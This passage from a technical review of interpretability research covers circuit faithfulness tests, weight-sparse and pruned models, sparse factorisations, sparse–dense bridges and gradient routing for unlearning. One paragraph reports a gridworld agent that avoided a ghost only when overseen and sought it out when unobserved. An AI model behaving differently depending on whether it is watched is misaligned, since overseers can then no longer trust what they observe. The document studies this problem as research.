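The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues has better support than Drori's circuits, because it correctly predicted a mistake by the unpruned model. Their 16-fold difference in circuit size is more open to doubt, because it comes from automatic pruning that they tuned to find smaller circuits. Drori thinks optimizing for small circuits produces appealing but misleading explanations. Pruning dense models can also produce misleadingly small circuits, so a more faithful method might make the difference larger or smaller.

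Removing a circuit from the full model, as Gao and colleagues did, provides some protection against invented circuits. For proofs that combine several rules, the researchers in the Lean study removed the circuit nodes that the corresponding single-rule circuits lacked. In a sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. But this kind of test shows only that the model needs the nodes, which could still do something different in the full model from what they do in the circuit.

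As another check, Drori found the 20 or so nodes whose removal most increased the task loss and counted how many were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. He wasn't convinced that this was the right measure either, because many of the missing nodes were active on nearly every input and may only keep the other activations in their usual range.

### Causal scrubbing

Drori suggests causal scrubbing as a partial solution. This method starts with a precise claim about what each node represents, then swaps in activations from other prompts that are equivalent under that claim. If the claim is right, the swaps shouldn't matter.

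Suppose a researcher claims that a node carries only the gender of the first name. To test this on a prompt about Leo and Mia, the researcher could replace the node's activation with its activation on a prompt about Samuel and Rita, because both first names are male. Nodes claimed to be irrelevant would get activations from randomly chosen prompts. The claim would fail for the attention node that seemed to track the first name, because its activation in the full model doesn't carry that information.

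Drori worries that causal scrubbing may be too strict. Its random swaps also disturb every small contribution that the claim leaves out, so a mostly correct claim could fail.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

Another reply to Drori's post, from a developer of the parameter decomposition method, proposes changing which nodes the test removes. Ordinary pruning switches off everything outside the circuit at once. If those nodes don't matter, switching off any subset of them should also be safe.

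The difference matters because the effects of removing different nodes can cancel. Suppose the circuit adds 2 to the score of the right answer, while outside the circuit node A adds 5 and node B subtracts 5. The full model's total is 2, and removing A and B together leaves it at 2, so both look irrelevant. Removing only A gives −3, which makes the model wrong. With thousands of nodes, a search can find many groups whose effects cancel in ways that lower the task loss. The proposed test therefore removes random subsets, or uses gradient ascent to find the subset whose removal does the most damage.

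Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used this test on an ordinary dense model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They broke its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They then looked for the pieces that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives that word a probability of 0.586. The table gives its probability after two kinds of pruning:

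| Pruning method | Pieces kept | All others off | Others turned down at random | Adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit did better than the model it was meant to explain, because it left out the parts that favour other words. Such a result is a useful warning sign, and it can appear without anyone trying to build a misleading circuit. The six pieces still closely matched the strongest parts of two pathways in the larger circuit, one that carries forward the information that "princess" is female and one that responds to the verb "lost". They also produced "her" after "The lady lost". A small circuit can therefore identify important parts of a computation while omitting most of it.

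Ordinary pruning can also miss a part that the model depends on. In a second example, the model has to close an angle bracket. In the full model, removing the pieces that write the output of the second layer's attention lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same pieces from the extracted circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. When an adversary chose what to switch off, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

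An adversary with too much freedom can break even a faithful circuit by combining many tiny, irrelevant effects. The reply to Drori therefore recommends making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts. The result also depends on how long the adversary searches. In the princess example, it searched for four steps. Across the whole decomposition, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, which leaves researchers to decide how much robustness to require.

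They expect the problem to affect much of the existing work on finding circuits with masks. Drori expected attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt, to be more faithful than his circuits, because the pruning behind them doesn't directly minimise the task loss. But attribution graphs can be unfaithful for another reason. Researchers often build them from cross-layer transcoders, networks that imitate a model's MLP layers with sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that a transcoder can match the model's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

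### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can avoid these problems with pruning by leaving the model almost intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single weight and examine when it matters across the full range of the model's training text. Marin-Llobet's goal for the project, as quoted in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), is to write a short program that correctly predicts when a weight matters.

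For each weight, a language model writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a small Python function that returns true or false for every token. For example, the description of one weight in Gao and colleagues' model returns true when the token is `import` or `from`.

Two scores measure how good a description is. Let *L* be the model's normal loss, *L*₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and *L_f* the loss with the weight restored only where the description is true. Then

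recovery = 1 − (*L_f* − *L*) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

The inverse score uses the same formula, but restores the weight only where the description is false. Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight only where the description is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the description is false lowers the loss to 2.3409, the inverse score is 0.1. The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse score. Both are 0.9 here, so the description passes the threshold of 0.75.

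A description that was true on every token would get a perfect score without explaining anything. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore reject any description that is true on more than half of the tokens. A random description that is true on half of them would score about 0.5, well below the pass mark.

A description might also fit chance patterns in the text that the language model was given. To check, the researchers split their text into 12 slices. They used one slice to write and select the descriptions, another to test them, and the remaining ten to test them again. A weight counts as robustly interpretable only if its average score over those ten slices reliably passes.

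| Model | Passes on the original slice | Passes on one new slice | Robust over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python code, which may be easier to describe with simple rules about tokens. On one new slice, Drori's sparse model has about twice the rate of his dense one. Over ten slices, it has more than six times the rate, because most of the dense model's apparent successes depended on which text the researchers used.

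The abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, for the share of weights in the sparse models that have a single short description. That range doesn't match any column of the main results. The ICML version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates on one new slice. The closest figure in the July paper's text is 20–30%, which covers only weights whose removal has a large effect on the loss. For nonzero weights in general, the robust rates of roughly 10 and 15% are the safest figures to use. The paper also concludes that the great majority of all parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the 98 or 99% of weights that are zero and do nothing.

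The pass rate varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which of four language models wrote the descriptions, but sparse models always passed more often than dense ones. Because the method removes one weight at a time, it could overlook a weight if another can compensate for its removal.

A good description establishes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. It can still reveal structure that isn't visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Of its 20 most influential input weights, six raise its activation on speech verbs, three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. The description of another weight, which lowers the activation on "would" and "could", fails the test with a recovery of only 0.27.

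Most of the descriptions concern a single token, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. Weights that depend on wider context or on meaning are therefore likely to fail even if they have a clear role. A weight in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit came close to failing for this reason. It stops the model from closing a string too early, but a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best description scored −0.98 when descriptions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight.

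## Adding sparsity to a model that is already trained

Circuits found in a weight-sparse model are only indirect evidence about the dense models that people use. Researchers have therefore also tried to add sparsity to models that are already trained. Their methods include retraining a model's attention layers, deleting some of its weights, rewriting its weight matrices as products of sparser ones, and training a sparse model alongside it. Some of these methods change the original model a great deal, so the circuits they reveal may belong to a new model that only behaves like the original.

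### Closing most of the attention links

In an ordinary attention head, every token takes in at least a little information from every earlier token, because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing language models to close most of these links. They gave the link from token *j* to token *i* a gate that is either open (1) or closed (0). The probability that it is open is

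σ(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*)

where *qᵢ* is the query at the token that reads and *kⱼ* is the key at the token it reads from. If the dot product is 4, the gate opens 98% of the time, and if it is −4, the gate opens 2% of the time. The head computes its usual softmax weights and then multiplies each one by its gate. It doesn't rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, so a head with all its gates closed passes on nothing. Ordinary heads lack this option, and many of them put their attention on the first token instead. In the retrained GPT-2, attention to the first token fell to almost zero from layer 5 onward.

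A penalty on open gates would raise the familiar problem of how strong to make it. Draye and colleagues instead fixed the prediction loss they were willing to accept, τ, and minimised the expected number of open gates subject to that limit. In practice, training minimises

Σ σ(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ*) + λ(*L* − τ)

where *L* is the prediction loss and λ adjusts itself. While the loss is below τ, λ falls and the model closes more gates. While the loss is above τ, λ rises and prediction takes priority. When the loss of one model spiked after about 100,000 steps, this adjustment eased the pressure on the gates until the model had recovered.

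| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Tokens per text | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit τ | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished with a loss within 0.01 of their limits. Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original loss, although the limits allowed it to rise by 0.02 and 0.04. A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 pairs in which a token can read from itself or an earlier token. If the 0.22% refers to those pairs, the average head in the retrained GPT-2 has fewer than five open links in the text.

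To measure circuits, the researchers then scored each head and link by replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt. They kept the highest-scoring components, froze the rest, and counted how many they needed to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the retrained ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many links. For example, GPT-2's circuit for continuing a repeated string of letters shrank from 61 heads to 9.

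The number of heads is a better measure here than the number of links, because retraining leaves so few links open that a circuit in the new model can hardly contain many. The method also scores each component separately instead of searching for a combination that performs the task correctly, so it has less opportunity to assemble a false circuit than the pruning that Drori tested.

Closing attention links doesn't separate concepts that share a neuron or a residual channel, so Draye and colleagues still had to train cross-layer transcoders to find features in the retrained GPT-2. The sparse attention made it easier to see how those features influence one another. On the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. Over ten such analyses, the original model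 needed on average 3.4 times as many heads to account for 90% of the influence between two features.

The retrained model also works differently from the original. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after retraining. For individual links within the same head, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues say they never meant to preserve the original circuits. Their method is therefore useful to someone willing to use the retrained model, but that model's circuits are an unreliable guide to those of the original.

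### Deleting weights from a vision transformer

A simpler approach is to delete a trained model's least important weights. This is called weight pruning, and it sets those weights to zero permanently, for every input, whereas the pruning in earlier sections switched off nodes to isolate the circuit for one task. If sparse weights alone made a model's decisions simpler, every pruned model would be easier to interpret.

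Zhang tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The main pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights first. A weight of 0.5 on an input of 0.1 scores 0.05, and a weight of 0.1 on an input of 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda deletes the 0.5 weight first even though it is larger. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the rest further to recover accuracy.

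This extra training could itself change the model's interpretability, so Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same training as a control. One score measures how well the most important neurons for a class distinguish that class from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.853, the model with 70% of its weights deleted scored 0.791, and the control scored 0.773. The extra training, rather than the pruning, therefore accounts for the drop, and pruning may have reversed part of it.

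Zhang also measured how easily the weights divide into groups. An algorithm split the inputs, neurons and outputs of each MLP layer into 12 groups with few strong connections between them. For each group, Zhang calculated the share of its connection weight that goes to other groups, then added up the 12 shares. The modularity gap is this total for randomly shuffled weights minus the total for the real weights, so a larger gap means a more modular layer.

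The gap rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 with 70% of the weights deleted and 1.03 with 90% deleted. The control stayed at 0.27, so the extra training didn't cause the increase. At 70%, the gap was only 0.33 when Zhang shuffled the surviving weights and left the zeros in place, so most of the new structure lies in which weights are missing. The 12 shares can total as much as 12, so even a gap of 1.03 is far from a clean division into modules.

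### Making the circuits comparable

To test whether decisions had become simpler, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes. A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the full model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class when every other node is fixed at its average value. As in Gao and colleagues' work, gradient descent trains an on/off switch for each of the 74,160 nodes.

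Zhang trained the circuits to match the model's own decisions, because circuits trained on the correct labels could learn rules that the model doesn't use. In one test, Zhang searched for a circuit that would assign images of an unrelated class to the target class. The resulting circuit was right on 92.9% of new images and used 19% of the original model's nodes. Drori similarly found a circuit for a nonsense pronoun task.

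Zhang also had to deal with the normalisation loophole from the previous section, in which removing nodes shrinks the divisor and magnifies whatever remains. Reusing the full model's divisor exactly, as Drori did, proved unstable. Nodes fixed at their averages sometimes made the activations much larger than normal, and nine circuits collapsed to zero nodes. Zhang therefore used a clamp, which divides by

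max(*s*_full, *s*)

where *s*_full is the divisor in the full model and *s* is the one in the circuit. In the earlier example, the clamp would keep the divisor at 4 instead of letting it fall to 0.2. If the circuit's activations grow instead, the clamp lets the divisor grow with them.

A circuit can also be smaller simply because it reproduces its model less well. Zhang measured this fidelity with Cohen's kappa:

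κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the full model assigns 10 of 100 images to the class. A circuit that never predicts the class agrees with the model on the other 90, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so κ is 0. Simple agreement would give such a circuit a high score, particularly in the models with 90% of their weights deleted, which rarely predict the class.

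For each class, Zhang found the model whose circuit had the lowest κ and trimmed the other models' circuits until they were no more faithful than that one. For American alligators, the original model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the least faithful one had 0.68. Trimming the original's circuit to 0.68 reduced it from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

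The rows for pruned models below show the versions that Zhang retrained on the correct labels:

| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Circuit size compared with the original | Share of surviving weights in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.7% | 0.27 | – | 22.8% |
| Control (extra training only) | 81.6% | 0.27 | +0.24 points | – |
| 70% of weights deleted | 80.4% | 0.54 | +0.75 points | 24.2% |
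| 90% of weights deleted | 61.5% | 1.03 | +0.72 points | 24.9% |

The original model's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, or about 11,000. The pruned models' circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. This range includes two versions that learned from the original model's predictions instead of labels. The control's figure comes from a separate comparison of three models, in which pruning added 0.58 points to the effect of the extra training. Deleting the smallest weights regardless of their inputs enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many of their nodes as before.

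The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Without the clamp, circuits in two of the pruned models appeared smaller than the original's by 0.18 and 2.32 points, though both differences could be due to chance. Pruned models also lose more accuracy when nodes are fixed at their averages. When Zhang did this to a random 10% of nodes, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, the model with 70% of its weights deleted kept 50%, and the one with 90% deleted kept 2%. This sensitivity could make a pruned model need a larger circuit. When Zhang instead gave the removed nodes their activations from other images, the circuits in the 70% model were still larger than the original's, but there was no clear difference for the 90% model.

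The order of the training images also affected the difference in circuit size. On 20 classes, one pruned model's circuits were 6.1 points larger than the original's when each class's images came before the others. Shuffling the images reduced the difference to 1.46 points.

A separate experiment shows that the circuits contain much of what each class depends on, though they are far too large for anyone to read. Zhang used Wanda to delete 70% of the model's weights without further training, which lowered its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring deleted weights that lay inside the original alligator circuit, a few percent of the model's weights, brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, this repair reversed 93% of the drop in the correct class's probability. Restoring the same number of weights from random nodes or other classes' circuits reversed at most 42%.

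Pruning didn't make the features of sparse autoencoders cleaner either. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, features from the control scored 0.673 for how well they distinguished their classes, and features from the model with 70% of its weights deleted scored 0.661. The autoencoder for the pruned model also reconstructed the model's activations slightly less well, so part of this small drop may come from the autoencoder. These features describe photographs, and pruning might affect a language model's features differently.

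### Why counting weights flatters a sparse model

The pruned models' circuits would have looked much simpler if Zhang had counted weights instead of nodes. With 70% of the weights deleted, the average circuit contains 24.2% of the remaining 30%, or 7.3% of the original number. A circuit in the original model contains 22.8%, so the circuit appears to have shrunk to less than a third of its size. With 90% deleted, the same calculation gives 2.5%, an apparent ninefold reduction.

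But deleting 70% of the weights at random would shrink any fixed set of connections to about 30% of its size without simplifying anything. The pruned circuits contain a slightly larger share of the remaining weights than the original circuits did of the full set, so pruning hasn't concentrated the decision in a smaller share of the model's connections.

The 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found is also measured in edges, so it needs the same caution. But Zhang's result doesn't show that models trained to be sparse lack simpler circuits. Drori usually found smaller circuits in them even when he counted nodes, although his extraction method was flawed. Zhang suggests that a model can organise its computation around a sparsity limit if the limit is present during training, whereas pruning removes weights after the computation has formed without that limit.

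This explanation is plausible because ordinary training doesn't push a model to keep a concept in one place, and deleting weights afterwards doesn't move the concept. But the two kinds of experiment also differ in other ways. Gao and colleagues removed up to 99.9% of the weights, and their tasks, such as choosing which quotation mark to use, were much simpler than recognising an alligator. Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would remove these differences.

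### Rewriting the weights as sparse factors

Pruning keeps the original neurons and channels. If those units mix concepts, a model with fewer connections still has mixed units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, create new units by replacing a weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparser matrices:

*W* ≈ *AB*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* define one new unit, which reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. If ten inputs feed the same ten outputs in fixed proportions, *W* needs 100 weights to connect them, while one new unit needs only 20, ten to read and ten to write.

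The method looks for the *A* and *B* that minimise

E‖*hW* − *hAB*‖²

with a fixed limit on their total number of nonzero entries. Here *h* is a vector of inputs that the matrix receives when the model processes ordinary text. An algorithm fits *A* while holding *B* fixed, then *B* while holding *A* fixed, and repeats this many times, keeping only the largest entries.

Using real inputs matters because a matrix can be closer to *W* and still predict text less well. Yan and colleagues also tried fitting *AB* directly to the weights, without any text. At their higher sparsity setting, the error relative to the size of *W* was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to inputs. But the version fitted to inputs had the lower prediction loss, because its errors were in directions that the model rarely uses.

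The new units are much less sparse than the neurons in Gao and colleagues' models. One of the matrices that Yan and colleagues replaced connects 3,072 neurons to 768 residual channels in GPT-2, so it has about 2.4 million weights. Their main setting allows half as many nonzero entries, divided among 768 new units. By that arithmetic, the average unit reads from about 1,340 neurons and writes to about 190 channels. Such a unit has too many connections for anyone to understand it by reading them one at a time, as researchers did for the circuit that closes strings.

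To compare circuits fairly, Yan and colleagues compared the methods' replacements only if they preserved the model's predictions about equally well, giving losses within 0.001 of each other when inserted into the model. They then ranked each method's units by their estimated effect on a task, selected the top ones, and used mean ablation to test whether those units were sufficient and necessary for the task.

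On four tasks in GPT-2, the new units reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer connections than transcoders or a modified version of Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition. The same was true on three tasks when the units replaced one matrix in each of several Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. The GPT-2 replacement used 16,384 tokens of text and raised the loss by 0.0009, whereas the transcoders used about 2 million tokens for a similar result.

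The circuit comparison has the same weakness as other counts of connections. A transcoder feature normally connects to all 3,072 neurons and all 768 channels. That makes 3,840 connections, 2.5 times as many as the average new unit, so the transcoder starts at a disadvantage. Yan and colleagues report that their circuits also contain fewer units, which is better evidence. But their method divides the matrix into only 768 units, while the transcoders divide it into 3,072 or 12,288, and a method with fewer, broader units will tend to need fewer of them.

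They also tested whether sparsity was responsible for the smaller circuits or whether any set of new units would do. Two other factorisations reproduced *W* exactly, but each of their units connected to nearly every input and output, and they needed more connections than the sparse units to preserve the same behaviour. Rewriting the matrix therefore isn't enough to reduce the number of connections, though units with 3,840 connections each were always likely to need more.

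### Replacing every matrix at once

Replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the model dense, so Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. The small errors in each layer accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero entries on a further 16 million tokens, without adding any connections, lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million.

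The decomposition used less than 1% as many tokens as training the sparse model. That figure excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so the comparison shows how few additional tokens researchers need to convert a model they already have.

The two models' circuits were about the same size on two of the tasks. On the other two, which require copying a name or a function's argument, removing the selected units from the sparse-trained model barely hurt its performance. Yan and colleagues count this in favour of the decomposition. But they selected only among MLP neurons in the sparse-trained model, while the decomposition also had units in the attention layers. Attention heads move information from one token to another, so the sparse-trained model may well have had good copying circuits in its attention layers, where the researchers didn't look. The model was also trained with a weak version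 of the method, with 68% of its weights at zero and no limit on activations.

Researchers can inspect and adjust the new units, but there is little evidence so far that each represents one concept. Yan and colleagues examined six important units in a circuit for predicting a year later than one mentioned in the text. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. Yan and colleagues also used one unit to edit the original model so that it favoured "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The edit had very little effect on seven unrelated prompts, but an edit computed directly from the prompt's own activations worked better.

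The decomposition is also not unique, because many pairs of sparse matrices can approximate the same *W*. Yan and colleagues warn that the result can depend on the text, the starting point and the allowed number of connections, so a researcher who repeated the decomposition with different settings might have to find the units for each concept again.

### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

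Gao and colleagues leave the dense model unchanged and train a weight-sparse model to follow its computation. Bridges translate the activations of each model into those of the other. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer, so a pair of four-layer models has eight bridges.

Each bridge has an encoder and a decoder. To predict the sparse model's activations, the encoder multiplies the dense model's activations by a matrix and keeps only the values with the largest magnitudes. The decoder maps the sparse model's activations back to the dense model's with a single matrix. A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder, but its features are the residual channels of a working model, whose sparse weights connect them from layer to layer.

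Training combines three goals. The sparse model has to predict the next token, the encoder and decoder have to predict each model's activations accurately from the other's, and the two models have to work when joined together. For the third goal, the researchers run one model up to some layer, translate its activations through the bridge, and run the other model's remaining layers on the result. They penalise any difference between the resulting predictions and those of the dense model.

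The joined runs are necessary because a translation can be accurate on average and still change the model's predictions. For example, a small part of the dense model's activations might determine which quotation mark comes next. Leaving it out would barely increase the average error, but the joined runs would penalise the omission because the prediction would change. A bridge at every layer also prevents the sparse model from reaching the same answer by an unrelated sequence of steps, since its activations have to correspond to the dense model's throughout. Within a single layer, the two models could still compute the same result in different ways.

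Gao and colleagues tested whether a concept found in the sparse model could control the dense one. They pruned the sparse model to find its circuit for a task, then chose by hand a channel that seemed both important and understandable. Because the decoder is a single matrix, changing that channel by an amount δ corresponds to adding

δ*d*

to the dense model's activations, where *d* is a fixed vector that depends only on the channel. Suppose the channel is 1 in double-quoted strings and −1 in single-quoted ones. To make a double-quoted string look single-quoted, they would add −2*d* to the dense model's activations.

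The first test used this kind of channel at the input to the last attention layer of a four-layer sparse model. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quote. As the researchers moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

The second test used another sparse model bridged to the same dense model. In Python, `while True` should be followed by a colon, while `return True` should end the line. Gao and colleagues found a channel at the input to the last MLP layer that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which need a colon. On code ending in `return True`, they moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They interpret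 this as a partial edit of the dense model's information about how the line should end. The dense model may hold the rest of that information in directions that this channel doesn't cover.

These tests are stronger evidence than similar behaviour alone, because the researchers used the sparse model to choose a change and the dense model responded as expected. But each test changed a single hand-picked channel, so neither shows that the dense model connects its concepts the way the sparse circuit does. Researchers could check this by changing a concept early in the dense model and seeing whether later concepts change as the sparse circuit predicts.

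Gao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. Reproducing a large model's entire behaviour in a sparse model would take too much computation, so they suggest training bridged models only on text that involves a particular concern, such as deception or refusing requests.

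## Assigning a chosen concept to a chosen part of the network

Penalties and sparsity limits don't control where training puts each concept, so researchers have to locate the concepts again in every new model. If they have labels for a concept, they can choose its location before training starts. They can let only a chosen part of the network learn from examples of the concept, or they can assign the concept to certain units and make the model's predictions pass through them.

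### Masking the gradient

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error on an example to find a gradient for every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the example. The mask allows learning where it is 1 and blocks it where it is 0. It changes only which parts of the network learn from the example, so the whole network still helps to make the prediction.

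To remove knowledge of a labelled concept from a model, researchers can add extra neurons to some of its layers before training. Whenever the training text involves that concept, they reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers, so the extra neurons do most of the learning. After training, they delete the extra neurons and briefly train the model on other text to repair any damage to its general performance.

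A model with two weights shows what the mask does. Suppose weights *a* and *b* both read an input that equals 1 when a text is about viruses, and the prediction is *a* + *b*. Both weights start at 0 and the right answer is 1. With a loss of ½(*a* + *b* − 1)², the gradient is −1 for each weight. An ordinary step at a learning rate of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to both. The mask sets the gradient of *a* to zero, so *a* stays at 0.

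| | *a* | *b* | Prediction | Prediction with *b* deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Masked training, one step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Masked training, five steps | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Ordinary training divides the concept between the two weights, so deleting *b* removes only half of it. With the mask, *b* learns the whole concept, but this takes more training steps.

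### Digits, California and virology

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on a small autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. They let the digits 0–4 train only the first half of the code and the digits 5–9 only the second half, and added an L1 penalty to make the halves specialise. They trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. It rebuilt 5–9 successfully but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is a demanding test because a code learned from only one of these groups of digits normally carries enough information to rebuild the other.

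Before training a language model with 303 million parameters, researchers chose a single residual channel, channel 0, to represent California. During training, wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient in layers 6–18 on every other residual channel. After training, the tokens whose output weights best matched channel 0 were forms of "California", followed by names such as Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento. Adding a number to channel 0 made the model write about California.

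Removing knowledge was harder. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. For comparison, they trained another model without these stories. They also tested representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a trained model to corrupt its representations of the unwanted text.

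When every forest story had a label, RMU raised the loss on forest stories the most, but further training on just 64 of them undid most of the effect. The model trained on filtered data withstood this retraining best. Gradient routing did about as well as RMU once the researchers corrected for general damage to the model. Gradient routing also raised the loss on other stories, and raised it more when the researchers routed more of the data.

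They then scaled the method up to 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on general web text. Finally, they retrained it for 20 steps on two texts from a collection used to study the removal of bioweapon-related knowledge, and recorded the lowest loss on other texts from that collection:

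| Test text | Original loss | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon-related collection | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Same collection, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deletion alone raised the loss more on general text than on the biology texts, so the 80 neurons held much more than virology. This is probably because the mask applied only to the 20 chosen tokens, so the neurons could still be trained on all the others. The evidence for selective removal is in the last column, where the loss is still 0.18 higher on the biology texts but only 0.03 higher on general text. This gap remains when the 20 tokens are excluded, so the model lost more than the ability to predict them. But training on only two texts is a very weak attempt at relearning.

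### How unlabelled examples end up in the same place

If developers have labels for unwanted text, they could delete that text from the training data. Gradient routing is more attractive when some of the labels are missing.

In the two-weight model, suppose that *b* has reached 0.97 when an unlabelled text about viruses arrives. No mask applies, so the training step changes both weights, but it adds only 0.016 to each because the prediction is already almost right. Deleting *b* afterwards leaves 0.016 of the concept. Filtering instead removes the labelled texts, so *b* is still untrained when the unlabelled text arrives. The error is then large, and *a* rises to 0.5 in a single step.

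Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help predict similar unlabelled text, which reduces the error that would otherwise make the rest of the network learn the same thing. But an unlabelled example that arrives before *b* has learned anything would still train *a*.

In the forest experiment, gradient routing removed more than filtering did whenever some labels were missing. DEMix, which gives each kind of text its own block of neurons, failed in the same conditions. It sent unlabelled forest stories to the general block while the forest block was switched off, so the forest block could not reduce the error on them.

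Absorption also worked for behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a small grid, where they wanted it to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The training process could label only some episodes with the square the agent had reached, and the agent could see which squares were under this oversight. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to head for a nearby ghost when there was no oversight. Cloud and colleagues instead routed the labelled episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, then used only the diamond module. With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much.

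### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses selective gradient masking, which computes every gradient normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero just before the update. Cloud and colleagues had earlier masked the gradients of activations, which blocks learning in the weights that feed a neuron but not in those that carry its output back to the residual stream. Masking activation gradients also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers.

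It also keeps ordinary text from relying on the region that researchers will delete:

| Label on the text | Designated weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Target concept | On | Designated weights only |
| Other | Off | All the other weights |
| None | On | All weights |

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish. They assigned Spanish to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. To imitate a poor classifier, they removed the labels from some of the Spanish text.

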